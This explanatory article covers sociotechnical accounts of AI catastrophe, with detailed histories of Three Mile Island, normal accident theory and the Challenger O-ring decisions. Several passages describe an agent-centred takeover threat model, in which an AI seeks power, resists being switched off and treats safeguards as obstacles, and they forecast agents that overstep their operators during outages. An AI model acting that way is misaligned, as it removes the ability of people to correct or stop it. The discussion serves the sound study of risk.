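# Sociotechnical Accounts of AI Catastrophe Without Autonomous Agents

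## What a sociotechnical account of catastrophe claims

A sociotechnical account of AI catastrophe explains large-scale harm by the way people, organizations, rules and machines work together. It does not require a machine with aims of its own. Researchers who reason this way come mostly from safety science, sociology and the study of organizations, and they draw on a long record of industrial accidents, many of which involved no AI. In the better-known explanation of AI catastrophe, an AI system pursues a goal that its makers never intended, and people fail to stop it. A company that worries about a machine's goals will spend its money differently from one that worries about its own deadlines and chain of command.

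### Origins in coal mines and disaster inquiries

A sociotechnical system is a set of people, organizations, rules and machines that together produce an outcome none of them produces alone. In a hospital ward, for example, whether a child gets the right dose of a medicine depends on the doctor who prescribes it, the software that suggests a dose, the nurse who gives it and the rule that a second nurse must check it. Suppose the software fills in the adult dose by default, and the ward is so short of staff at night that nurses skip the second check. One night a tired doctor accepts the suggestion and the child gets too much. An investigator looking for a broken part will find a program that ran as specified and a doctor who made an ordinary slip. In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) call this property emergence, meaning that the behaviour arises from the interaction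 of the components and nobody can predict it by studying them one at a time.

The term "sociotechnical" comes from studies of British coal mining. Around 1949 Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, began to study a colliery in South Yorkshire. The newly nationalized industry was adding machines, but productivity was not keeping pace, and absenteeism averaged 20%. Trist (1981) recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that mechanized "longwall" mining had done away with the small groups that used to run the whole cycle of work. Each man now had a single task, and supervisors coordinated the work, often by coercion. In one new seam, however, the miners had brought back self-governing groups at a higher level of mechanization, and absenteeism was low, accidents were infrequent and productivity was high.

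Trist and Bamforth published their analysis of the longwall method of mining in 1951. The mining work led to the idea that results depend on the fit between people and equipment, so it makes little sense to design either one alone. Trist later applied this idea to the work group, the whole organization and society at large. The original evidence was a modest comparison of one seam with the conventional parts of the same pit, and the Tavistock researchers were interested in output and working life rather than in explaining catastrophes.

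The British sociologist Barry Turner based *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) on a close reading of public inquiries. *Barry Turner* (Bills, Costello and Cattani, 2023) sets out the sequence he found. People begin with accepted beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions to match. An "incubation period" follows, often years long, in which events that contradict those beliefs accumulate. People miss or misread these events because a more visible problem takes up their attention, because the complaints come from outsiders, or because nobody wants to fear the worst. Then some incident exposes all of them at once. Turner thought that by that stage the nature of the last error hardly matters. He remarked that "Large-scale disasters need time, resources and organization", because one person's mistake seldom does great damage unless an organization carries it further.

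Turner believed that people could foresee and prevent such disasters. Bills and colleagues point out that Charles Perrow, whose theory of "normal accidents" came six years later, held that some accidents in complex technologies cannot be prevented. Turner's optimism also depends on organizations learning from what goes wrong. Pidgeon and O'Leary (2000), in *Man-made disasters*, found that organizations can be very resistant to such learning, partly because of blame and internal politics.

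### Two explanations of AI catastrophe

An agent-centred account explains AI catastrophe as the result of an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend. Misalignment is the mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. In these accounts, the system is usually an AI agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan toward goals, adapt over multi-step tasks and interact with its environment "with little to no human oversight".

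The strongest version of the argument does not assume that an AI system hates humans or is conscious. A system may learn objectives in training that differ from the ones its developers intended. Greater intelligence does not by itself correct the error, because a high level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis). Almost any goal is also easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, holds resources and is free to act, so a capable planner has a reason to secure those things whatever its final goal (the instrumental convergence thesis). If such a system plans better than its overseers and has access to networks, money or laboratories, it may take control of what it needs and keep it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, illustrates this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a superintelligent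 machine tasked with making paperclips eliminates humans because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain usable material.

This explanation depends on the system having a goal. Unlike a faulty valve, a planner with a goal may look for a way around the repair crew and treat each safeguard as another obstacle to plan for. But the argument depends on a series of conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that resources and continued operation could be useful to a system, but that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power or resist correction.

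A sociotechnical account explains catastrophe mainly by how the system around the machine is structured and how it works. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) defines an "AI system" as the whole deployed arrangement, which includes the trained model and its data, the purchasing rules, the review process, staff incentives and the economic pressures on the firm. The paper draws on a finding from safety science that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system, and a model's good scores on tests of fairness or alignment are necessary but not sufficient for it.

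Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, or from hypothetical future inventions, especially where such questions draw attention away from real systems. The finding that many past accidents had no broken component is not enough to support this conclusion. It is good evidence against looking only at components, but much weaker evidence about a component that can plan, since the reactors and shuttles in the accident record had no such component.

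### Accident, misuse and structure

Much writing on AI risk divides it into misuse, accidents and structure, following *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Misuse is harm from people who use AI unethically, as when a criminal automates fraud. An accident is harm from an AI system that behaves in ways nobody intended. These two categories were already familiar, and both direct attention to the last step before the harm, to a bad user or bad engineering. *Thinking About Risks From AI* added structure, meaning the environment in which people make decisions, including their incentives. Technology can make that environment more dangerous even when it works as designed and nobody abuses it.

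Their historical illustration is the European railway network of 1914. The trains ran as they should, but their interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped to bring on the First World War and widen it. AI could similarly destabilize nuclear deterrence. If it helps one country track another's missiles and submarines, the second country may fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI is involved in the fighting.

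Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, a risk has a structural cause if changing the behaviour of one person or one machine would leave the risk about the same. They suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likens the idea to what the AI researcher Andrew Critch calls a "Robust Agent-Agnostic Process", which runs in much the same way whoever carries out its steps.

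The categories of accident and structural risk overlap. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigations later showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, though commentators had at first blamed its vision software. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash was an accident with a structural cause, so classifying it as only one or the other would omit part of the explanation.

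The original 2019 division counted an AI agent with the wrong goal as a very large accident. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, report that misuse, misalignment and structural risk are now common categories, which gives the agent-centred account its own category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead uses malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The names vary, but each set includes a category for harms without a single culprit or fault.

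### What "without autonomous agents" can mean

Writers use the phrase for three quite different situations, and evidence from one does not carry over freely to another.

Some of the cases these accounts cite involve no AI, such as the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Diane Vaughan drew the idea of a "normalization of deviance" from the Challenger case. Because investigators have examined such cases in great detail, the cases are the best evidence that organizations can produce disasters nobody wanted, though they apply to AI only by analogy.

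In other cases, such as the Uber car, AI is a component without aims of its own. Flehmig and colleagues describe another case, a station for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen, where an AI system predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds and warns the control room. If the system is nearly always right, badly trained operators may stop paying attention. A small sensor glitch, combined with an operator's slight doubt about the system, may also lead the operator to ignore a critical warning.

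A sociotechnical account can also include AI agents, as long as the explanation does not depend on their aims. Imagine that every hospital in a country uses an agent to keep medicines in stock. News of a shortage arrives, all the agents order extra within a minute, and by evening the warehouses are empty, although each agent did what its hospital wanted. One can test for such cases by assuming that every agent is perfectly aligned and asking whether the harm still happens. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses the term "systemic risk" only for cases like this, in which interacting agents affect the wider world, and not for failures inside the group of agents. Chin and colleagues make a similar point about control, which they define as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control of their food supply through disruption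 alone, without any AI gaining control of it.

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) extends this to the largest scale. It argues that the gravest risks of very advanced AI come from bad incentives and governance gaps inside society that existed long before it, and that what looks like an attack from outside is often a symptom of them. This may be so, but a poorly governed society can also build an agent with dangerous aims. The check with perfectly aligned agents would then give a different answer, because the harm might not occur without those aims.

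### How large a catastrophe

"Catastrophe" covers outcomes of very different size, and arguments about AI often start at one size and finish at another.

| Outcome | What it means | What an argument for it must show |
|---|---|---|
| Local disaster | Deaths, injury or ruin in one place, industry or country, with help available from outside | A mechanism that produces the harm |
| Mass death | Millions of deaths across many countries, after which humanity can recover | Also, how the harm spreads faster than people can stop it |
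| Existential catastrophe | Human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential or control over its future | Also, why recovery never comes |

Sienicki and Sienicki divide the existential level into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have lost all real influence over civilization's direction. They require a separate argument for every step from a first failure to one of these endpoints. For example, good evidence that organizations neglect warnings supports the step from a hazard to an accident, but doesn't help establish whether survivors could rebuild.

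Extinction is the hardest catastrophe to bring about. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, described his team's search for ways it could happen in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team judged that firing all the world's nuclear warheads, more than 12,000 of them, would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team found conceivable ways to cause extinction with combined pathogens or extremely strong greenhouse gases, but concluded that none could happen by accident, because each would require an AI with the objective of causing extinction and the means to keep going after society had collapsed.

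If that is right, it is a serious problem for anyone who argues that failing institutions could lead to extinction without an agent, but it is less decisive than it sounds. In the paperclip story, humans die as a by-product of another goal, so even the agent-centred account may not need an explicit wish for extinction. Vermeer also deliberately left out collapse and disempowerment, the outcomes that most sociotechnical arguments are about. Kasirzadeh proposes that many smaller AI harms could weaken institutions, markets and public trust until an ordinary shock causes a collapse with no recovery. She calls this accumulative risk, in contrast to the single decisive event that the philosopher Toby Ord has in mind when he writes about existential catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, would not require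 a disaster. Both ideas still need an explanation for the last row of the table. Slow harm gives people time to notice and reverse it, so anyone who predicts permanent harm has to explain why they would not.

For every case, we therefore need to ask what produced the harm and how large harm of that kind could become. The Uber crash was fairly clearly caused by a disabled brake and by the career and market pressures that led engineers to disable it. A manufacturer that made the same choice for a million cars could kill a great many people before anyone ordered a recall. But nothing about these causes would prevent the recall, so the crash doesn't support a prediction of mass death across many countries, let alone extinction.

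## Three Mile Island and normal accident theory

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station near Middletown, Pennsylvania, where one of the two reactors partly melted down on 28 March 1979. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents from this accident. It holds that certain technologies will eventually have serious accidents no matter how carefully people run them. Critics have challenged nearly every part of the theory, including Perrow's interpretation of Three Mile Island. Several writers have applied the theory to AI.

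### The accident, step by step

The reactor heated water in a closed primary loop, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. In the steam generators, this water heated a separate secondary loop, whose steam drove the turbine. A tank attached to the primary loop, called the pressurizer, held water under a cushion of steam that kept the pressure steady. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole primary loop contained. The vessel around the core had no water gauge because it was always full in normal operation, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

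At 36 seconds past 4 a.m., the pumps that fed the secondary loop stopped. Water had probably leaked into the compressed-air lines that worked some of the valves, as it had at least twice before. The turbine shut down within two seconds and the reactor at eight, but radioactive material in the core went on producing about 6% of the earlier heat, which had to be removed. Three backup pumps started automatically, and an operator saw that they were running. He did not notice that a valve was closed on each of the two backup lines, so no water was getting through. Two lights on the panel showed that the valves were closed, but a yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody has explained why he overlooked the other. Staff had closed both valves for a test two days earlier and may never have reopened them. Craig Faust, one of the operators, opened them eight minutes into the accident. Investigators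 later concluded that the delay made no significant difference to the outcome, though it distracted the crew from the real problem.

Meanwhile, the primary loop had heated up, and the rising pressure had opened a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer, as designed. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure was low enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The light on the control panel showed only that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, not whether the valve had closed, so the crew assumed that it had. According to an emergency procedure, a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below the valve meant that the valve was open. But the valve had been leaking for weeks, and the crew were used to readings of around 200°F. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered seeing about 230°F that morning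 and attributing it to leftover heat. The recorded temperatures went as high as 285°F.

Two minutes into the accident, the pressure had dropped so far that emergency pumps began forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the primary loop. This was the right response to a leak. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operator Edward Frederick concluded that the pumps were adding too much water. If the pressurizer filled completely, the loop would "go solid", losing its steam cushion, and the crew would struggle to control the pressure. About two and a half minutes after the pumps had started, Frederick shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

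At first the water level in the pressurizer rose because the water was heating and expanding. From about five and a half minutes on, water around the core was boiling, and the steam pushed liquid up into the pressurizer, which looked full while the core was losing the water that covered it. No instrument showed the crew the water level in the core. The low and falling pressure pointed to a leak, and government investigators later thought it should have alerted the crew. But the two readings conflicted, and the crew trusted the pressurizer level, which their training had taught them to watch.

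More than 100 alarms went off within minutes. The computer's printer jammed and at one point ran an hour and a half behind. Shortly after 5 a.m. the pumps that circulated the coolant began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water. Fearing damage to the pumps, the crew had turned off all four by 5:41. The top of the core then emerged from the water. At 6:22 someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, possibly at the suggestion of a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift. The crew did not turn the emergency pumps back on for nearly another hour.

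Over half the core melted. Almost all the radioactive material stayed inside the plant, and the NRC estimates that the 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Studies found no detectable effects on anyone's health.

### From one reactor to a theory

Perrow had never thought about industrial accidents before the government commission investigating Three Mile Island asked for his help, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. The commission put most of the blame on the operators. Perrow disagreed in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). He argued that cutting the emergency cooling became an "error" only after people had worked out what was happening, and even an official of Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, called the readings mysterious.

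Perrow's later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, traced the accident to four failures, any of which the crew could have handled easily if it had occurred alone. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, listed six. The number depends on how one divides up the events, but either way the damage came from the combination of failures.

Perrow therefore distinguishes two kinds of accident. In a component failure accident, such as a dam collapse, a part breaks and the damage spreads in a way people can understand, even if they cannot stop it. In a system accident, which he also calls a normal accident, two or more failures interact in a way that the designers did not anticipate and the operators cannot understand in time. Component failure accidents are far more common, and Perrow thought people could prevent them.

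Two properties make a system prone to system accidents. The first is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can readily see. It is high where parts sit close together, share supplies or feed back into one another, and where operators have to rely on indirect readings. At Three Mile Island, water got into the compressed-air lines, connecting two systems that had separate functions.

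A tightly coupled system has so little slack that trouble in one part reaches others before anyone can step in. Perrow pointed out that the steam generators in this design could boil dry two or three minutes after losing their water supply, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in two designs by other firms. During the accident, the generators at Three Mile Island boiled dry in less than two minutes.

A system can have one property without the other, which gives Perrow's chart four cells:

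| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing, trade schools | Universities, research firms |

Universities are full of unexpected interactions, but a department can find another teacher for a course or reverse a bad decision next term. When a dam fails, everyone understands what is happening, but there is no time to correct it. Perrow expected system accidents in the top right cell, where people neither understand what is happening nor have time to correct it.

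Designers cannot check every interaction because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 parts have 45 pairs and 100 parts have 4,950. Multiplying the parts by ten therefore multiplies the pairs by 110. The number of three-part combinations grows even faster, from 120 to 161,700. Safety devices are also parts, so adding them creates more possible interactions. At Three Mile Island, the plant had added the misleading light after an earlier failure of the same valve.

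Still, these figures are upper limits, since most parts of a real plant never affect one another. If engineers divide 100 parts into ten sealed groups of ten, and the groups affect each other only as wholes, each group contains 45 pairs and the groups themselves form another 45. The total is 495, a tenth of the original number. How fast the interactions multiply therefore depends a good deal on the design.

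Perrow also saw a dilemma about who should be in charge. Complex interactions call for decentralized control, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. Tight coupling calls for centralized control, because events move quickly, the steps have to follow a fixed order, and only those at the top can see the whole system. Perrow doubted that an organization could do both without a massive redesign that would make the plant less efficient. At Three Mile Island, the crew made the leak much worse by following a rule from above never to let the system go solid.

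### What "normal" means

Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are an inescapable possibility in a system of this type. They may still be rare, and the theory gives no rate. If 70 reactors run for 30 years (2,100 reactor-years) and a system accident happens on average once in 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one is about 88%. If it happens once in 100,000, the chance is about 2%. Perrow would call the accident normal in either case, but a government deciding whether to build the reactors would want to know which rate was right.

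In his 1981 article, Perrow counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear power before Three Mile Island and expected about sixteen more in the next five years. "Near accident" is too vague for anyone to judge this forecast fairly, but the NRC still describes Three Mile Island as the most serious accident in US commercial nuclear power history.

Perrow did not want to give up every technology in the top right cell. He also considered how many people a single accident could kill and whether society had an alternative to the technology. In his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), he proposed abandoning only nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restricting genetic engineering and some marine transport, and keeping chemical plants and aircraft while making them safer. His case against nuclear power relied partly on the electricity market of the time, when reactors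 supplied about 12% of US electricity and more than twice that amount of non-nuclear capacity stood idle outside peak demand.

Perrow's later work makes it harder to argue that normal accidents lead to catastrophes. In *Accidents, Normal* he wrote that the best-known disasters of the 1980s, including Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger and the gas leak at Bhopal in India, were not really system accidents, because people had made large and clearly avoidable mistakes. Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Hundreds of chemical plants had the same potential for decades, but only Bhopal had a disaster on that scale. The US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as bad. They were not, because a catastrophe also needs the right wind, a crowded neighbourhood and people who have had no warning. Even if normal accident theory is correct about how accidents begin,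 the size of the harm depends on conditions that the theory does not cover.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, on 24 September 1977, almost the same accident began at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The steam generators lost their water supply, the relief valve stuck open, the level in the pressurizer rose and the crew cut the emergency cooling. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that all five licensed operators involved thought cutting the cooling was right. After about twenty minutes, Derivan realized what was wrong. The reactor was running at only about 9% of capacity, and the core was undamaged.

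Babcock & Wilcox, which had built this reactor too, sent an engineer, Kelly, to investigate. On 1 November 1977 Kelly wrote a memo suggesting that the company give operators guidelines on when to cut the emergency cooling. The proposal moved slowly between departments. According to Perrow, a colleague finally asked the responsible manager about it at the water cooler. The manager replied offhandedly, "no problem", and the colleague could not tell which problem he meant. Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had separately written an analysis of how a rising pressurizer level could lead operators to leave the core without enough water. The NRC received it in November 1977 and Babcock & Wilcox in April 1978, but neither passed the warning on to Three Mile Island.

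This history poses a problem for Perrow's account, because one engineer had seen the sequence happen and another had worked it out on paper, so it could have been anticipated. The sociologist Hopkins (2001) argued in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* that the accident was not normal in Perrow's sense, and that management failures, especially in communicating information, readily explain it. The objection matters more because Three Mile Island is the theory's model case and Hopkins thinks the theory applies to few accidents.

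Perrow had discussed both warnings twenty years earlier and drawn the opposite conclusion. Utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports a year on events that might affect safety, and the NRC had no reasonable system for analysing them. He thought people could pick out the two important documents only in hindsight. The right instruction was also unclear. Some experts at Babcock & Wilcox feared that Kelly's advice would cause plants to go solid. The company sent out new instructions after the accident, but they proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the next version moved back towards the old rule.

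Derivan later found the full text of a reply to Kelly's memo, in which an engineer named Walters assumed that pressure and pressurizer level would fall together in any leak. This is wrong for a leak at the top of the pressurizer, where the relief valve sits. Babcock & Wilcox made the same assumption in its training, and operators could fail their certification exam for letting the system go solid, or fill completely with water. The company therefore had a communication problem and also misunderstood how its own reactor would behave in this kind of leak.

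That partly supports Perrow, but his statement that the accident "was not a preventable one" is too strong. Babcock & Wilcox had a real case to study and Michelson's analysis on file, and it had months to consider them. The accident was close to incomprehensible to the operators, who had only minutes, but the industry could have understood it, and a short instruction about this one type of leak would probably have prevented it.

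The utilities responded in 1979 by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to make sure that plants learned from each other. It inspects its members' plants and circulates the lessons of incidents among them. The NRC calls it the industry's own "policing" group. Perrow had warned against simply connecting all the plants and agencies, because everyone would be overwhelmed by signals. An institute that sorts the reports and checks whether plants act on them reasonably addresses that worry. The absence of a worse American accident since then suggests that the reforms helped. But the NRC also tightened regulation, required better training and instruments, and placed at least two resident inspectors at each plant, so it is hard to know how much the institute contributed.

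### Organizations that rarely fail

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organizations that do dangerous work but have very few accidents, such as US air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They called them high-reliability organizations. Karl Weick and colleagues later listed traits these organizations share, including a preoccupation with failure, a reluctance to accept simple explanations and a habit of deferring to whoever has the relevant experience. On a carrier, at least three people check the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Perrow's dilemma about control can be solved if authority can move to the front line in an emergency and back again afterwards.

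Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts that these cases prove much. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) object that the researchers selected organizations for their good records, so the studies cannot establish that the practices they observed caused those records. The researchers also observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could easily postpone flights in bad weather. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft. The sailor has authority to take only one kind of action, which is almost always safe. At Three Mile Island, cutting the emergency cooling seemed safe to the operators, but it helped to uncover the core. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on near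 misses with American nuclear weapons and also found the high-reliability account weaker.

### Do the categories hold up?

Leveson and colleagues also criticise Perrow's chart, which places nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most accident-prone systems, even though no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and commercial flying is remarkably safe. The chart puts manufacturing in the safest cell, but oil refineries and chemical plants, which they count as manufacturing, have high accident rates. They argue that Perrow was wrong to classify whole industries, because coupling and complexity are properties of particular designs. US reactors resembled one another because of a political decision to favour one basic design, and other countries built different ones.

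Perrow can partly answer this by saying that his theory is about system accidents, and a refinery can have a terrible record through ordinary component failures. A fair test would count only system accidents, in systems classified by someone who didn't know how often they failed. But Perrow admitted in a footnote that he may have inferred complexity and coupling from a rough idea of each industry's accidents. The chart is therefore a poor basis for prediction, though it is still useful for describing systems.

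Leveson and colleagues also argue that an accident can happen without any part failing. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software mistook a normal vibration of the unfolding legs for touchdown and switched off the engines. Every part did what its specification required. This example extends Perrow's idea about interactions more than it refutes it, but it weakens the case for his pessimism. Engineers can often fix a design problem by removing a hazard or separating the parts, which, unlike adding backups, need not make the system more complex.

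Few people have tested the theory statistically. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 US petroleum refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a significant relationship (p = .01) between a refinery's available resources and its accidental releases of hazardous substances. Wolf treats scarce resources as a source of tight coupling, because a small budget leaves a plant less slack. But many of these releases may have been ordinary leaks, which a shortage of money could cause without any complex interaction. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, which uses a sample of the same size from the same years, reports the relationship in an analysis that controls for complexity and coupling. This suggests that resources affect releases independently of both. Wolf's most useful conclusion is that tight coupling may come from managers' budget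 decisions as well as from the technology, in which case managers can also undo it.

### AI on Perrow's chart

*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) was an early attempt to place AI on Perrow's chart. It judged the AI of the time to be complex but loosely coupled, since few systems fed the output of one model into another, and expected future models to be complex and tightly coupled, like nuclear plants. It also added two properties to Perrow's complexity and coupling. AI is widely available, so failures can start anywhere in the world, and it is incomplete, because it works only up to a certain level of accuracy. The paper gave the example of a self-driving car with a language model connected to its brakes and steering, where a screen asking the user to confirm each operation would loosen the coupling.

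Bianchi and colleagues' evidence for complexity was mainly that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and that nobody could interpret its workings. Perrow described a different property. A model can be completely opaque and still have few ways to affect anything else if it only writes text for a person to read. They were right, though, to focus on what people would connect to the models.

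By 2026 companies were connecting AI agents to the controls of their own computer systems. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Lorin Hochstein (2026), who writes about failures in complex software, considers a proposal by the entrepreneur Boris Tane to put agents "on call". The agents would respond first when a service breaks down, fix what they could and call a human only for something truly new. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases. A controller has to be complex to deal with many different situations, and agents are. But their complexity also makes the combined system harder for people to understand. Hochstein fears an incident that the agents cannot solve and make worse by trying. By the time people join in, they face the original fault along with everything the agents have done to it, and may have to fight agents that are still attempting repairs.

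This is a forecast, and Hochstein gives no estimate of how often it would happen. Tane would answer that the agent hands over when it meets something new. But the crew at Three Mile Island could tell that something unusual was happening and still treated it as a series of problems they already understood. One supervisor testified that each decision "was based on something we knew about". An agent that explains every reading by a familiar fault would have no reason to hand over. Hochstein also worries, based on a security incident earlier in 2026 involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, that agents will pursue their goals by means no colleague would use. That concern is separate, because the failed repair could happen even if every agent's goals exactly matched those of its operators.

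Whether such an AI deployment is tightly coupled depends mostly on what happens if someone pauses it. *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a tightly coupled process as one that, once started, has to finish within a certain time. By that standard, much of today's AI is loosely coupled. A doctor can leave an AI-drafted letter until tomorrow, and a programmer can reject an agent's code or restore the previous version. The same agent becomes part of a tightly coupled system when a company lets it restart servers and redirect traffic without approval during an outage. Driving software is tightly coupled too, since a car on a motorway cannot wait for advice, but a crash usually involves only a few vehicles. Automated trading is also fast, and it is connected to the whole market.

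Coupling can also arise between organizations that each have plenty of slack. Suppose a thousand firms use the same model to answer customers, and the supplier releases a faulty update overnight. By morning they all have the same problem, and those without a second supplier have no quick substitute. Perrow would recognize both the shared connection and the lack of alternatives. Any firm could loosen the coupling by keeping the old version or a rival model ready, at some cost.

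The confirmation screen that Bianchi and colleagues recommend helps only if the person has time to think and can find out what is happening. Operators were in charge throughout the accident at Three Mile Island, but they left the valve open for more than two hours because their panel showed the command to close it, not whether it had closed. An agent that reports "restart command sent" leaves its supervisor in much the same position. To know whether the repair worked, the supervisor needs a separate measurement of whether the server is running.

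## The Challenger launch and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals in a joint of one of its two booster rockets had failed, letting hot gas escape. The operators at Three Mile Island had minutes to make sense of a combination of faults, but NASA's booster managers and engineers had known for more than four years that hot gas could damage the seals. From 1984 they discussed the damage repeatedly before flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used this history to show how an organization comes to accept departures from its own standards as normal, a process she called the normalization of deviance.

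### A joint that opened instead of closing

Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah, supervised by NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster was a stack of steel casings filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed every "field joint", where workers at the launch site connected two sections. A layer of putty protected the rings from the heat. At ignition, pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap between the steel parts and close it, with the secondary ring as a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

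In 1977 Thiokol tested a casing by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing. The joint opened by up to 0.052 inches, although Thiokol's engineers had calculated that pressure would tighten it. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and recommended a redesign. Thiokol did not think the opening would cause significant problems, and a NASA review committee judged the motor satisfactory in 1980.

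### How the limit moved

The first damaged O-ring came back from the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. Hot gas had eroded the primary ring of a field joint to a depth of 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion ever found in a field joint on a recovered booster. Thiokol suspected that holes in the putty had let the gas through in a narrow jet, and began testing other ways to apply the putty. Nobody raised the damage at the review that cleared the next flight, although the written standard still allowed no hot gas to reach the rings.

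Further tests in 1982 convinced Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the backup. Once the motor reached about 40% of its maximum pressure, the joint could open too far for the secondary ring to seal. They moved the joint from "Criticality 1R", where R stands for redundant, to "Criticality 1", meaning that a single failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983. Several managers testified that even after the reclassification, they still expected the backup to work in all but the worst cases.

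The tenth flight, in February 1984, came back with erosion in a field joint and in a nozzle joint. This time Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. NASA approved the next flight on that basis. Erosion of up to 0.090 inches was now acceptable, with a margin of about 5%. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, later described the margin as a factor of two and a half. He was comparing the 0.125 inches of erosion that a ring had survived in later tests with the worst erosion seen in a field joint, not the worst predicted.

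Some of the damage came from a safety check. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they sealed. Because putty could hide a bad seal at low pressure, Thiokol and NASA raised the test pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch (psi). The higher pressure blew more holes in the putty, which let hot gas through. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% at 50 psi to 56% at 100 and 88% at 200. Thiokol and NASA staff testified that they knew of the connection. They accepted it because they wanted to be sure the rings sealed.

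In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far. For the first time, gas got past the primary ring of a field joint and reached the secondary ring. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly found the grease between the rings as black as coal. Thiokol concluded that cold made this "blow-by" more likely, but pointed out that Florida had just had its worst temperature change on record, and called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". NASA now tolerated gas beyond the primary ring, partly because there was a second ring, although the agency had officially stopped counting on that ring two years before.

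Thiokol then measured how quickly a squeezed ring springs back when the metal moves away. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

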